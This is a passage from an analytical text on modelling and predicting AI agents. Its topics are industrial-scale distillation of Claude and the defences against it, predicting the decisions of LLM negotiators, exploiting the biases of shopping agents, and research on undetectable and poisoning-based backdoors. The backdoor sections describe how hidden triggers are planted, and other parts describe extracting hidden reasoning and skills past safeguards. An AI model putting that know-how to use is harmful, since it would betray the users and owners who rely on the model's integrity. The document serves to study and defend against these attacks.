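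Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models'. Anthropic says Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Anyone studying Moonshot's Kimi model through its answers at the time was partly studying Claude. Modellers normally assume that all the behaviour they record comes from one target, which would have been wrong here.

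### How good the evidence is

Anthropic says it traced the campaigns with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the matter and cites the campaigns in arguing for limits on advanced chip exports to China.

The US government backed the accusation in a September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

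Some of the detail in the advisory looks careless. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after the original versions of both models were out. The agencies may have meant later updates. It is also unclear how much the advisory relies on what Anthropic and its competitors told the government.

China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless, threatened countermeasures, and said distillation "is a common practice" among AI companies, including American ones, according to KLKN-TV's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. The ministry had responded similarly to an earlier accusation about Moonshot's Kimi K3. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* notes that the ministry flatly denied then that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while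 arguing that companies in both countries distil models all the time. The second argument is true of distillation in general, but it does little to answer a charge about fraudulent accounts.

Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked it about Anthropic's claims in October, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

Sources also disagree about how much distillation has contributed to the Chinese companies' progress. The three agencies call it the core of the companies' development strategy. In testimony to a US Senate committee in April, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) found strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models, but called distillation far from the only factor in their progress. Exchange counts can't settle this, because they don't show how well the student models would have performed without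 Claude.

### Skill without the same choices

How closely a student follows its teacher depends partly on the training method. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the student learns to give a high probability to the teacher's exact words, which pushes it towards the teacher's choices. This is the maximum-likelihood fit from policy reconstruction, applied to text.

In *reinforcement learning*, the student writes its own answers and a grader scores them. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had used Claude as such a grader. A student trained this way learns to write answers that Claude would score highly, which might be quite different from the answers Claude would write. For example, if five repairs to a faulty program would all pass its tests, a student that always writes the second one gets full marks but never matches a teacher that always writes the first.

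Benchmark scores hide such differences because they measure accuracy, not fidelity. A teacher and a student that each get 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right may agree on all 100 or on as few as 80.

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues tested how closely student image classifiers match their teachers. The students disagreed with their teachers surprisingly often, even when they were large enough to match them perfectly, mainly because training tended to settle on a different solution. Closer agreement did not always make a student more accurate, so a company that wants a capable student has no particular reason to keep training until the two agree.

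With language models, people can easily mistake a similar style for similar behaviour. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the trained models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's. More careful tests showed that the models had learned ChatGPT's style, but that training had closed little or none of the gap between them and ChatGPT on tasks the training data did not cover well.

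That result doesn't show that distillation fails in general, because the students were small and their training data was tiny compared with what the 2026 campaigns collected. The campaigns also concentrated on a few skills, and imitation should work best on tasks that the training data covers well. The result is still a warning for prediction, since a modeller who judges a surrogate by whether it sounds like the target may trust it in situations that the training data left out.

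According to CW Pakistan, the US State Department said in a cable that models distilled without permission can appear competitive on selected benchmarks without fully matching the original's performance.

Anthropic didn't say in its February and September reports how often Qwen, Kimi or any other student now gives the same answer as Claude. A researcher could easily test this by putting the same new questions to both models and comparing their answers where Claude is wrong. The researcher should also test a third model, trained without Claude's answers, for comparison, as in Jagielski and colleagues' experiment with the Instagram classifier.

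### The advantage of sharing the target's weights

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues tested how well a strong language model could predict another model, the target, after training on records of the target's behaviour. They compared it with the target itself, which they had trained to predict its own answers. They asked both predictors about the target's answer to some prompt, for example whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option.

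The target predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, even when the other model was generally more capable. Binder and colleagues take this as evidence that a model has some access to its own tendencies beyond what its recorded behaviour shows. They found the effect on simple tasks but couldn't reproduce it on more complex ones, so it may not extend to the long tasks the distillers cared about.

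*Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Cloud, Le and colleagues, gives another reason to think that shared weights matter. The researchers gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait, then trained a student model on the rest. The student also acquired the trait, but generally only if it and the teacher had started from the same base model.

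A simplified version of their mathematical argument shows why. Suppose that both start with weights θ₀, and that training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount d, to θ₀ + d. Let J be the table of numbers that records how much each output changes when each weight changes. On any set of training prompts, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J·d. One small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by

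η · Jᵀ · J · d

where η is the step size. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply it by the teacher's own change d:

η · dᵀ · Jᵀ · J · d = η · ‖J·d‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's, whatever the prompts are about. Training on prompts about numbers can therefore affect what the student says about owls. If the student starts from different weights, the difference in outputs is no longer J·d and the argument fails. Even when the argument holds, a step can bring the weights closer overall and still make some answers less like the teacher's.

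Stanton and colleagues had seen something similar with image classifiers. Training brought a student into close agreement with its teacher when the student's starting weights were close enough to the teacher's.

DeepSeek, Alibaba and the others don't have Claude's weights to start from, so they can't get fidelity this way. An owner whose model is built on a public one is much more exposed, because a rival can train the same base model on the target's answers and perhaps pick up habits those answers never show openly.

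A rival that wants to predict an agent built on Claude doesn't need to distil a student model. It can open an ordinary account and give the same version of Claude the same situation. The rival is then using the same weights as the agent, without seeing them, and has to guess only the owner's prompt and whatever other information the agent receives. Distillation is useful to a company that wants to own, sell or modify the resulting model, which prediction doesn't require.

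The distillers also had little reason to stay with one target, because a student model can learn the same skill from several teachers. According to Anthropic, when it released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Zhipu first tried to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model, but gave up because the safeguards degraded the results, and turned to an older Claude model and one from another US company. A modeller who needs to predict what Fable will do can't substitute another company's model, and mixing several models' answers would make the prediction worse.

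### Fewer exchanges and missing safeguards

Anthropic also ran its own distillation experiments and reported in September that distillation can greatly improve a student's programming, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. This is imprecise, because Anthropic gave no number and the campaigns ranged from 400,000 to 151 million exchanges. The finding also concerns the student's skill rather than its ability to predict Claude's choices. To predict those to a given accuracy, a student could need many more exchanges, or fewer if the modeller cares about only one kind of choice.

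Anthropic found that a student can learn dangerous skills even from exchanges that contain little about dangerous subjects, because a student that reasons better does better at nearly everything. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* similarly warns that a student trained on many harmless answers about programming may learn skills that also help it attack software. OpenAI is studying how much more of this skill a student acquires from the teacher's exact reasoning than from the answers and summaries that users normally see.

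Anthropic adds that the safeguards that stop people from misusing Claude do not transfer to the student. This is plausible because some safeguards are separate programs that check requests and answers, so a student trained on ordinary answers never learns them. Others are refusals that Anthropic has trained into Claude, but a distiller who wants working code has little use for refusals and will collect few.

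This is a safety concern because someone could get help from the student that Claude would refuse to give. It also means that the student will fail to predict many of Claude's refusals. If Claude refuses 1% of a set of requests, and the student never refuses but matches Claude's answers to the rest, its fidelity is 99% even though it predicts none of the refusals. Refusals are off-path behaviour here because the distillers chose the questions, and few were ones that Claude would refuse.

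A modeller who wanted to predict Claude's refusals could send it borderline requests and record which ones it refuses. A few thousand well-chosen examples might be much more useful for this than Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, though a student model trained on them would learn very little about programming.

### Protecting the reasoning

Anthropic and OpenAI have put much of their effort into hiding the chain of thought. Claude's interface now shows users a summary of the reasoning instead of the original, and Anthropic uses separate classifiers to block attempts to extract the original. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026), early evidence suggests that its new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%.

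In its fuller statement, quoted by The Straits Times, the company said that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. This doesn't mean their traffic has fallen by 99%, since they may still collect as many final answers as before. Even if a campaign like Alibaba's shrank by 99%, about 1.5 million exchanges would remain, ten times the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. If student models can improve with far fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, a cut of that size might slow a distiller without stopping it.

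OpenAI reports an even larger improvement. It had automated attackers try to recover reasoning a model had generated for an earlier prompt. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. Both the model and the safeguards changed, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. The attackers were also OpenAI's own, and a determined rival might find methods they missed.

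The protections also affect honest customers. Anthropic puts its rate of false alarms below 0.1%. If that is a share of all requests, a business that sends 10,000 harmless requests a day could have up to ten of them blocked. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* explains that since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests even when Claude returns no answer. Several developers had to change their software to fit the new restrictions. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, and it doesn't know how long the protections will keep working.

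Hiding an agent's reasoning does more to stop others copying its skills than to stop them predicting its decisions. A full transcript is very good training material because it shows a student model how to get from a problem to its solution. It would also help someone trying to predict the agent, because it might reveal what a decision depended on. But even without the transcript, anyone who deals with the agent can record its decisions, such as accepting an offer, buying a share or refusing a request.

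The three US agencies recommend going further and subtly altering the responses that suspected distillers receive. This could make a student less faithful, since it would learn from answers that Claude gives only to suspects. Customers flagged by mistake would also get altered answers, with no error message to warn them.

### Sharing the luck between accounts

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that never makes an individual answer worse. A language model normally chooses each token at random, according to probabilities it has calculated. The method leaves those probabilities unchanged and controls the random draws.

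The simplest version covers a model that takes no prompt. The provider keeps a secret list of random *seeds*, numbers that each fix all the random draws for one answer. Every account's first request uses the first seed, its second request uses the second, and so on. Within one account, the answers are still independent and have the usual probabilities. But someone with 100 accounts gets the same first answer 100 times.

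Suppose a modeller wants to estimate how often a model answers "heads" or "tails", and the true frequencies are 60% and 40%. With ordinary sampling, one request from each of 100 accounts gives 100 independent answers, and the typical error is about 5 percentage points. With shared seeds, all 100 accounts get the same answer, so the typical error is about 49 points. To improve the estimate, the modeller has to send more requests from each account, which makes the accounts easier to detect.

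In general, if a distiller has K accounts and sends T requests from each, the gap between the student's error on its training data and its error on new data shrinks in proportion to

1/√(K·T) with ordinary sampling
1/√T with shared seeds

These are bounds on the gap, though Diao and colleagues argue that they are close to the actual gap. The second bound is √K times as large as the first, or about 155 times as large for the 24,000 accounts that Anthropic reported in February.

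The full version handles real users' prompts by grouping those with similar meanings. The seed depends on the group and on how many prompts from that group the account has already sent. Accounts that ask similar questions therefore get related answers, and the protection is strongest against a distiller who concentrates on a narrow skill.

Diao and colleagues tested the method on image generation, mathematics and programming. For images, they spread the queries over 50 accounts. For text, they used a large Qwen model as the teacher and three much smaller models as students. The students did worse under the defence, but the answers a single account received stayed as good as before.

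By this measure an honest customer loses nothing, because the measure is calculated for each account separately. A company whose employees have their own accounts might notice a difference. If ten of them ask for a slogan for the same product, each gets a good slogan, but all ten may get the same one. Two pupils who ask the model the same essay question for the first time could also hand in identical essays.

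The method also hides only behaviour that varies from one answer to the next. If a model always refuses a certain request, a single query from one of the 24,000 accounts would have been enough to reveal this.

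## Language-model negotiators and shopping agents predicted from a few games

The distillers collected millions of Claude's answers, but someone about to haggle with an unfamiliar agent may have seen only a few of its earlier deals, or none. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested how well a modeller in that position can predict the agent's next decision. The modeller never saw the prompts or code of the 91 target agents.

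### Familiar games, unfamiliar players

The agents played two games, usually over several rounds, and sent a written message with each offer. In *bargaining*, two agents take turns proposing how to split a sum of money, and delay can reduce what each gets. In *negotiation*, a buyer and a seller haggle over the price of one item. Each knows what the item is worth to itself, but often not what it is worth to the other.

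The target agents came from a student competition in December 2025. All 34 teams had to build on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or its smaller version, Flash-Lite, so their agents differed mainly in prompts, decision rules and fallback code. The researchers counted each revised version as a separate agent, so the 91 agents are not all independent designs.

The modeller's general knowledge came from an earlier tournament in which 13 language models from six companies played more than 60,000 games with identical prompts. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and four older Gemini models, but not the model behind the targets.

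For each target, the modeller received complete records of K earlier games, with K between 0 and 16, and predicted the target's decisions in other games. The modeller never questioned the target, so this was passive observation.

### How the predictor works

The predictor treats each decision as a row in a table, with three groups of columns.

*Game features* describe the situation, including the round, the current offer, up to five previous offers and the replies to them, the cost of delay, and each side's valuation if it is public. *Dialogue features* represent the messages. An embedding model turns the text of the current round into 384 numbers that reflect its meaning, and a standard statistical method compresses these to five.

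The third group comes from the *Observer*, a small language model with one to three billion parameters. It reads the game so far, then a prompt that stops just before the model would write "accept" or "reject". The researchers discard its answer and keep its hidden state, the numbers it computes before answering.

TabPFN, a program pretrained to make predictions from small tables, then combines everything. It receives up to 3,000 decisions by the 13 tournament models and all the decisions in the target's K games. An extra column marks which agent made each decision, so the program can learn how the target differs from the general pattern. The Bayesian poker modeller similarly started with a prior about players in general and adjusted it to the opponent's hands.

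### Much of the answer before the first game

Shapira and colleagues scored predictions of whether a target would accept an offer using the *AUC* (area under the curve). This is the chance that the predictor rates a randomly chosen accepted offer above a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If a predictor gives three accepted offers scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two rejected offers 0.6 and 0.2, the accepted offer scores higher in five of the six accepted-rejected pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

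The table shows the results for the Observer that did best with 16 games.

| Earlier games of the target | AUC in bargaining | AUC in negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Before seeing any of the target's games, the predictor already had half of its eventual advantage over guessing in bargaining and nearly nine tenths in negotiation. Sixteen bargaining games contain only about 50 decisions to accept or reject, whereas the rock-paper-scissors modeller, who started with no knowledge of how players behave, needed hundreds or thousands of rounds to estimate a single frequency. Here, knowledge of the population replaced most of that interaction, and the modeller could collect that knowledge without the target's owner noticing.

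Part of this success is unsurprising, because almost any agent accepts a generous offer. Three of the eight versions of the negotiation game in the competition also allowed only one offer, and an agent that refuses it earns nothing. The experiments with reduced tables support this explanation. In negotiation, removing the game features lowered one version's AUC from 0.83 to 0.62, while removing the column that identified the agents lowered it only to 0.82. In bargaining, removing that column lowered the AUC more, from 0.83 to 0.78, so individual habits seem to matter more there.

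With 16 games, the Observer raised the AUC by four or five points. Its hidden states were much better predictors than its answers, which the method discards. When the researchers used one Observer's stated probability of accepting as the prediction, the AUC was 0.55 in bargaining and only 0.40, worse than guessing, in negotiation.

The researchers also gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the target's earlier games and asked what the target would do next. In negotiation, this scored 0.49 with no earlier games and 0.79 with 16, even though the targets ran on the same model or its smaller version. But the researchers had turned off the model's extended reasoning to save money. In a small trial with reasoning on, Gemini matched the Observer method's 0.86 in bargaining when given eight games, but fell behind with 16. Much stronger models are now available, so this comparison is weak evidence of how well direct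 questioning would work today.

### Predicting the next offer

Predicting the size of the target's next offer calls for a different measure. *R²* compares the predictor's squared errors with those of someone who always guesses the average offer:

R² = 1 − (sum of the predictor's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that does worse than guessing the average scores below 0. In bargaining with 16 earlier games, the typical score was 0.62 without the Observer and 0.68 with it. Asking Gemini directly scored −0.3. In negotiation, game and dialogue features alone scored 0.86, and adding the Observer made no clear difference.

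Shapira and colleagues report that the Observer cut the typical error in predicting the next offer on a $10,000 split from $552 to $473, or 14%. This may overstate the improvement, because the share of the variation left unexplained, 1 − R², also fell by 14%, from 0.378 to 0.324, and that share is based on squared errors. If the dollar figures come from the same calculation, the typical error would have fallen by only about 7%, to $511. Either way, it is roughly 5% of the money at stake. The test left out agents whose offers hardly varied, which would presumably have been the easiest to predict.

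These were controlled games with 18 combinations of rules and payoffs, and the targets shared a base model, so a mixed population of agents in a real market could be harder to predict. Nobody used the predictions to bargain. AUC measures only how well the scores rank offers by whether they will be accepted. A predictor that gave every offer half its true chance of acceptance would have the same AUC as one that gave the true chances, but a modeller relying on the halved chances could easily misjudge whether to make an offer or hold out for a better one.

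### Does prediction pay?

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, built an agent that does act on its predictions. It haggles repeatedly with the same opponent, and before each move it does the following:

1. It thinks of several different strategies, usually five, and writes an offer and message for each.
2. A second language model reads the record of past games, summarises how the opponent behaves, and plays the opponent's part.
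3. The agent plays out the rest of the game against this simulated opponent once for each candidate move.
4. It makes the move that earned the most in simulation.

The method is a version of fictitious play that uses a language model instead of a count of past moves. The researchers instruct the simulator to assume the best outcome for the agent whenever its prediction is uncertain. This makes the simulator a less faithful copy, but encourages the agent to try new things.

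A record of past games helped little without such a method. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash haggled 20 times with their full history available, their results were mostly no better in the last five games than in the first five.

The next table shows gains over the same model's ordinary play when a seller with a cost of 43 meets a buyer with a budget of 63. Gains are on the paper's own scale, with margins of about 1 to 3 points. The table also includes two versions for comparison. One has a language model rate the candidate moves without simulating the opponent, and the other simulates the opponent but doesn't deliberately vary the strategies.

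| Base model and role | Full method | Rating without simulation | Simulation without varied strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, buyer | 3.0 | 0.7 | −1.2 |
| Claude, seller | 2.8 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Qwen, buyer | 10.0 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| Qwen, seller | 18.5 | 18.1 | 11.6 |
| Llama, buyer | 4.8 | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| Llama, seller | 14.7 | 10.6 | −1.3 |

The full method does at least as well as the alternatives in every row, but not all of the gain comes from prediction. With Qwen as the seller, almost all of it was achievable without simulation. Simulation helped most clearly for Qwen and Llama as buyers. In most rows, it did little unless the agent had varied strategies to choose from, since predicting the replies to five similar offers doesn't help much.

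With Gemini, the method used about 11 times as many tokens as ordinary play when choosing among four candidates, and considering up to ten brought no clear further gain. The extra tokens may be worthwhile for a large deal, such as a supply contract, but not for a small one, such as the sale of a second-hand bicycle.

Liu and colleagues also give a theorem on how much reward an agent can lose by planning against an imperfect simulator. If the simulator's probability for any event is off by at most ε on each of the opponent's turns, the theorem limits the loss to the sum of these errors, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1. The correct limit is twice that, because the simulator can overrate one move and underrate another. For example, suppose two messages propose the same deal, and the opponent would accept 50% of the time after the first and 69% after the second. A simulator that is off by 10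 points can put these at 60% and 59%. The agent then sends the first message and loses 19 points, not 10. Over five opponent turns, with errors of 4 points each, the agent could lose up to 40% of the reward range. This is a worst case, and in the experiments the simulator got better at picking the best move as the record grew.

*EpiAgent* (2026) helps estimate how useful it is to know part of a hidden prompt. It gives every player a secret persona, such as a patient or an urgent bargainer, and trains a small language model through self-play to guess the other player's persona and choose moves based on the guess. The model earns a reward when its guess makes the opponent's next message more probable, but is never told during training whether the guess is right. Type-based reasoning similarly favours the candidate that best predicts the next action.

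The trained agent then played against an untrained one under three conditions. In bargaining, a player's reward is 0 for a deal at its worst acceptable price and 1 for a deal at its target price. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, a player gets 1 for winning a five-round match and −1 for losing.

| Game and role | Random persona supplied | Agent's own guess | True persona supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
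| Bargaining, buyer | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Bargaining, seller | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Poker, first player | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Poker, second player | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

In three of the four roles, the agent's own guesses captured more than 70% of the difference between a random persona and the true one, but as the seller they captured only about a quarter. These differences probably exaggerate the value of a good model, because a wrong persona can be worse than none. A fairer comparison is with an agent that had the same amount of training but did not guess personas explicitly. Averaged over five kinds of opponent, *EpiAgent* earned 0.32 as the seller and 0.09 as the buyer, while the other agent earned 0.25 and 0.04. The gain is modest, and *EpiAgent* was tested on the same few personas it had trained with, whereas a real owner's prompt could contain anything.

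### Finding a shopping agent's weaknesses

A seller whose customers use AI agents to shop has an easier task than a negotiator, because the seller can run experiments to learn what makes an agent pick one product over another.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that shows eight products in two rows of four. For each of eight kinds of product, they created 500 versions of the page with random changes to positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels such as "Sponsored". They recorded which product each agent chose and fitted a standard formula, in which product j gets a score Uⱼ from its features and the agent picks it with probability

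exp(Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ)

All three models tested favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the first column, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the middle two. The fitted formula gives GPT-4.1 about a 37% chance of choosing the top-left of eight identical products and about a 4% chance of choosing the bottom-right one. Telling the agents to ignore position did not significantly reduce the effect.

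A seller can edit its product's description even if it can't control where the product appears. Allouah and colleagues gave a second AI agent data on competitors' sales and had it rewrite a product's description once. This significantly raised the product's market share in a quarter of the experiments. The average gain was 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on which model did the shopping.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much money a sentence in a product description is worth to a shopping agent. They showed the agent two equivalent products, added the sentence to one, and raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. The price increase at that point is the sentence's value. It is a switching point like the airport attacker's, but the agent's choices are partly random, so the researchers used 1,152 trials for each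 sentence.

Six kinds of wording were worth between 1.6% and 21.4% of the product's price, but tests at equal prices hid these differences because each wording won at least 95% of the time. With the strongest wording, a seller could charge about $121 and still win half the recommendations against an equivalent $100 product. One effective wording told the agent that 9 out of 10 buyers keep the product, which gave it no more information than the competing description's statement that 1 in 10 returns it.

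The values differ between models and can also depend on the prompt, so a seller who tests the wrong model or prompt may choose the wrong sentence. But a seller can just keep the descriptions that win more sales, as *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) points out, without running a formal experiment or knowing that the agent has a bias. The paper adds that AI agents show their biases uniformly and consistently. A phrase that sways one copy of a shopping agent is therefore likely to sway the others, whereas human shoppers may respond differently from one another.

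A seller can privately test a shopping agent's base model on as many invented products as it likes. In the FTC's account of Project Nessie, by contrast, Amazon had to change its own public prices to learn how rival stores responded.

### Rehearsing against the same model

The same is true of negotiators. A modeller who knows or guesses which model the target is built on can buy access to it, as a rival could with Claude, and rehearse:

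1. Write several prompts that the owner might plausibly have used.
2. Have the model play many practice games with each prompt, and record how often it accepts each offer.
3. In the real negotiation, compare the target's moves with these records to see which prompt fits best.
4. Before each move, try out the possible offers on the best-fitting copies.

Suppose that in rehearsal, a copy told to close deals quickly accepts 70% of offers of $4,000 out of $10,000, while a copy told to hold firm accepts 20%. Each time the target accepts such an offer, the odds that it has the first prompt rise by a factor of 3.5. If the two prompts were equally likely to begin with, three acceptances make the odds about 43 to 1 in favour of the first. A few real games are enough because most of the learning happened in rehearsal.

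Rehearsal also removes the risk that a probe will spoil the real interaction, as a single defection does against grim trigger. A modeller can make an insulting opening offer to a thousand copies of a negotiator without affecting the real deal, and the owner has no way of noticing.

Agents with the same base model tend to behave alike, which helps the modeller predict them. *EpiAgent* assigned personas partly because language-model agents otherwise drift towards similar, average strategies, which would have left little to infer.

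None of these studies tested rehearsal from start to finish. When both negotiators ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Liu and colleagues could have tested the closest case by simulating the opponent with the same model. They deliberately used Flash-Lite instead, to prevent what they call self-modelling bias, so their results don't show how much using the same model would have helped.

*A private prompt* still hides a good deal about how an agent will behave. In bargaining, 16 games raised the predictor's AUC from 0.67 to 0.83, even though nearly all the targets shared one of two closely related base models, so the predictor must have learned something more from those games. Some of that may have been the habits of Gemini 2.5, which it couldn't have learned from the 13 tournament models. Rehearsal would have revealed those habits without any games against the target. The rest came from the students'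 prompts and code, and could be learned only from the target's own games. Even those games may not reveal an instruction that applies only to very large orders, or code that takes over when the model's answer makes no sense.

*A private valuation* is harder to learn in advance because it can change with every deal. When Liu and colleagues drew a new cost for the seller in each game, their buyer still did well, so it had learned something about the seller's behaviour that held across costs. But a modeller who knows how a target behaves can often work out its valuation during the deal. Suppose rehearsal shows that a selling agent always lowers its price by half the gap between its last price and its secret minimum. If it asks for $100 and then $80, its minimum must be $60.

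The owner could prevent this by having the agent name one price, chosen without regard to its minimum, and never change it. The agent's offers would then reveal nothing about the minimum, but the agent would lose every buyer whose limit was slightly below that price.

Earlier tests can mislead when an agent's model changes. Allouah and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference switched from the bottom row of products to the top when Google replaced a preview of the model with the official release. A seller relying on tests of the preview would have aimed for the wrong row. But sellers could also buy access to the official release, so they could rerun their tests immediately.

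## Planted triggers, rare behaviour and opponents who learn from each other

A seller who tests a shopping agent on invented products learns how it treats ordinary offers. The tests may reveal nothing about how it responds to a secret signal, or about behaviour that occurs once in a million requests. If the agent is also modelling the seller, even its ordinary behaviour can change in response to what the seller learns.

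### A backdoor made from digital signatures

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a dishonest company to train its loan classifier. The company adds a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get a loan approved by changing a few minor details of the application. The bank can test the classifier on as many applications as it likes before using it.

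The backdoor relies on digital signatures. Someone with the secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The company builds the classifier as follows:

1. It treats most of each application as a message and a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amounts, as a possible signature.
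2. It adds a signature check, using the public key, that runs alongside the ordinary classifier.
3. If the signature is invalid, the bank gets the ordinary classifier's answer.
4. If the signature is valid, the backdoor replaces that answer with the one the company wants.

To find any input on which the original and altered classifiers differ, a tester would have to forge a signature. If a random guess is valid with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, a tester making a billion guesses a second would need about 10²² years to find a valid signature.

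Goldwasser and colleagues show that a dishonest trainer can add such a backdoor to any classifier, and that no efficient test with query access can detect it. Their proof assumes only that *one-way functions* exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

The automaton with a secret opening hid its behaviour in a similar way, but anyone who saw its diagram could find the opening, and anyone who saw it used once could repeat it. The altered classifier contains only the public key, so even someone with all its weights can't feasibly find an input that triggers the backdoor. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone create new ones either. But someone who inspects the weights might notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to conceal.

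Their second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a method that draws a network's first layer at random and trains only the last layer. The dishonest company follows this method exactly, except that it draws the first layer from a slightly different distribution that depends on a secret key. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving problems about high-dimensional grids that cryptographers believe are infeasible. However, anyone who sees one triggered input can learn to trigger the backdoor on any other input.

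Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. This is true for testers who only have query access. For testers who also have the weights, the proof covers only two simple training methods, each for a network with one hidden layer. Most networks start from random weights but then go through much more training, and it is an open question whether a backdoor that these testers can't detect would survive it.

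### Who can plant such a backdoor

An attacker can't plant a backdoor this strong just by adding bad examples to the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. If 10,000 labelled examples are enough to teach the model to recognise the triggers, a defender with 10,000 similar examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises them too. The attacker therefore can't use examples to install a trigger that nobody can learn to recognise from examples.

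Kaneko tested this on four open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models classified 86% to 94% of new lists correctly, and the defender's models 85% to 93%. Under a hard rule, the model had to multiply the numbers by 16 secret weights, add the results, divide by 1,024, and check whether the remainder was at least 512. Both sides' models scored about 50% on this rule, no better than guessing, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

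With only 16 numbers, the hard rule is too difficult for the usual way of training neural networks, but a cryptographer might still be able to solve it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about ordinary training than about cryptography. The defender also received labelled triggers, which a real defender may not have. In another test, triggers had to contain several secret strings. The defender used an existing search tool to find likely triggers in the attacker's model. This worked well for up to eight strings, but with ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples.

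Someone therefore has to put a cryptographic backdoor into the model some other way, such as by writing it directly into the weights. Kaneko cites work by Draguns and others, who did this with a transformer. An agent's owner, or a company that trains the agent for the owner, could do the same.

### What a keyed policy costs

Cryptography could also hide an agent's everyday choices. A *pseudorandom function* combines a short secret key with an input to produce an output that looks random to anyone without the key, even if they can choose many inputs and see the outputs. An agent could play matching pennies by applying such a function to the record of the game so far. Its policy would be deterministic, but a modeller who knew everything except the key could not do noticeably better than guessing. The scheme meets Kerckhoffs's standard, with an actual key that the agent's owner can change.

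Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that an efficient method for learning any finite automaton from random examples, even one that did only slightly better than guessing, could break well-known cryptographic systems such as RSA. This limit applies mainly to passive observation, since Angluin's algorithm learns automata efficiently when the modeller can choose the inputs and get counterexamples. Pseudorandom functions, however, stay unpredictable even when the modeller chooses the inputs.

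However, an agent that has to act sensibly can't leave many of its decisions to a pseudorandom function. Suppose a bank's loan program always makes the right decision, and the bank replaces a random share q of its decisions with keyed coin tosses. Half of the tosses give the wrong answer, so

accuracy = 1 − q/2

If the bank's program makes a fraction q of its decisions by coin toss, a modeller who has learned its normal rule predicts all the normal decisions and half of the coin tosses, so the modeller is also right 1 − q/2 of the time. If the bank randomises 10% of its decisions, the program makes the right decision 95% of the time and the modeller predicts 95% of its decisions. The bank could reduce the modeller to guessing only by deciding every application by coin toss.

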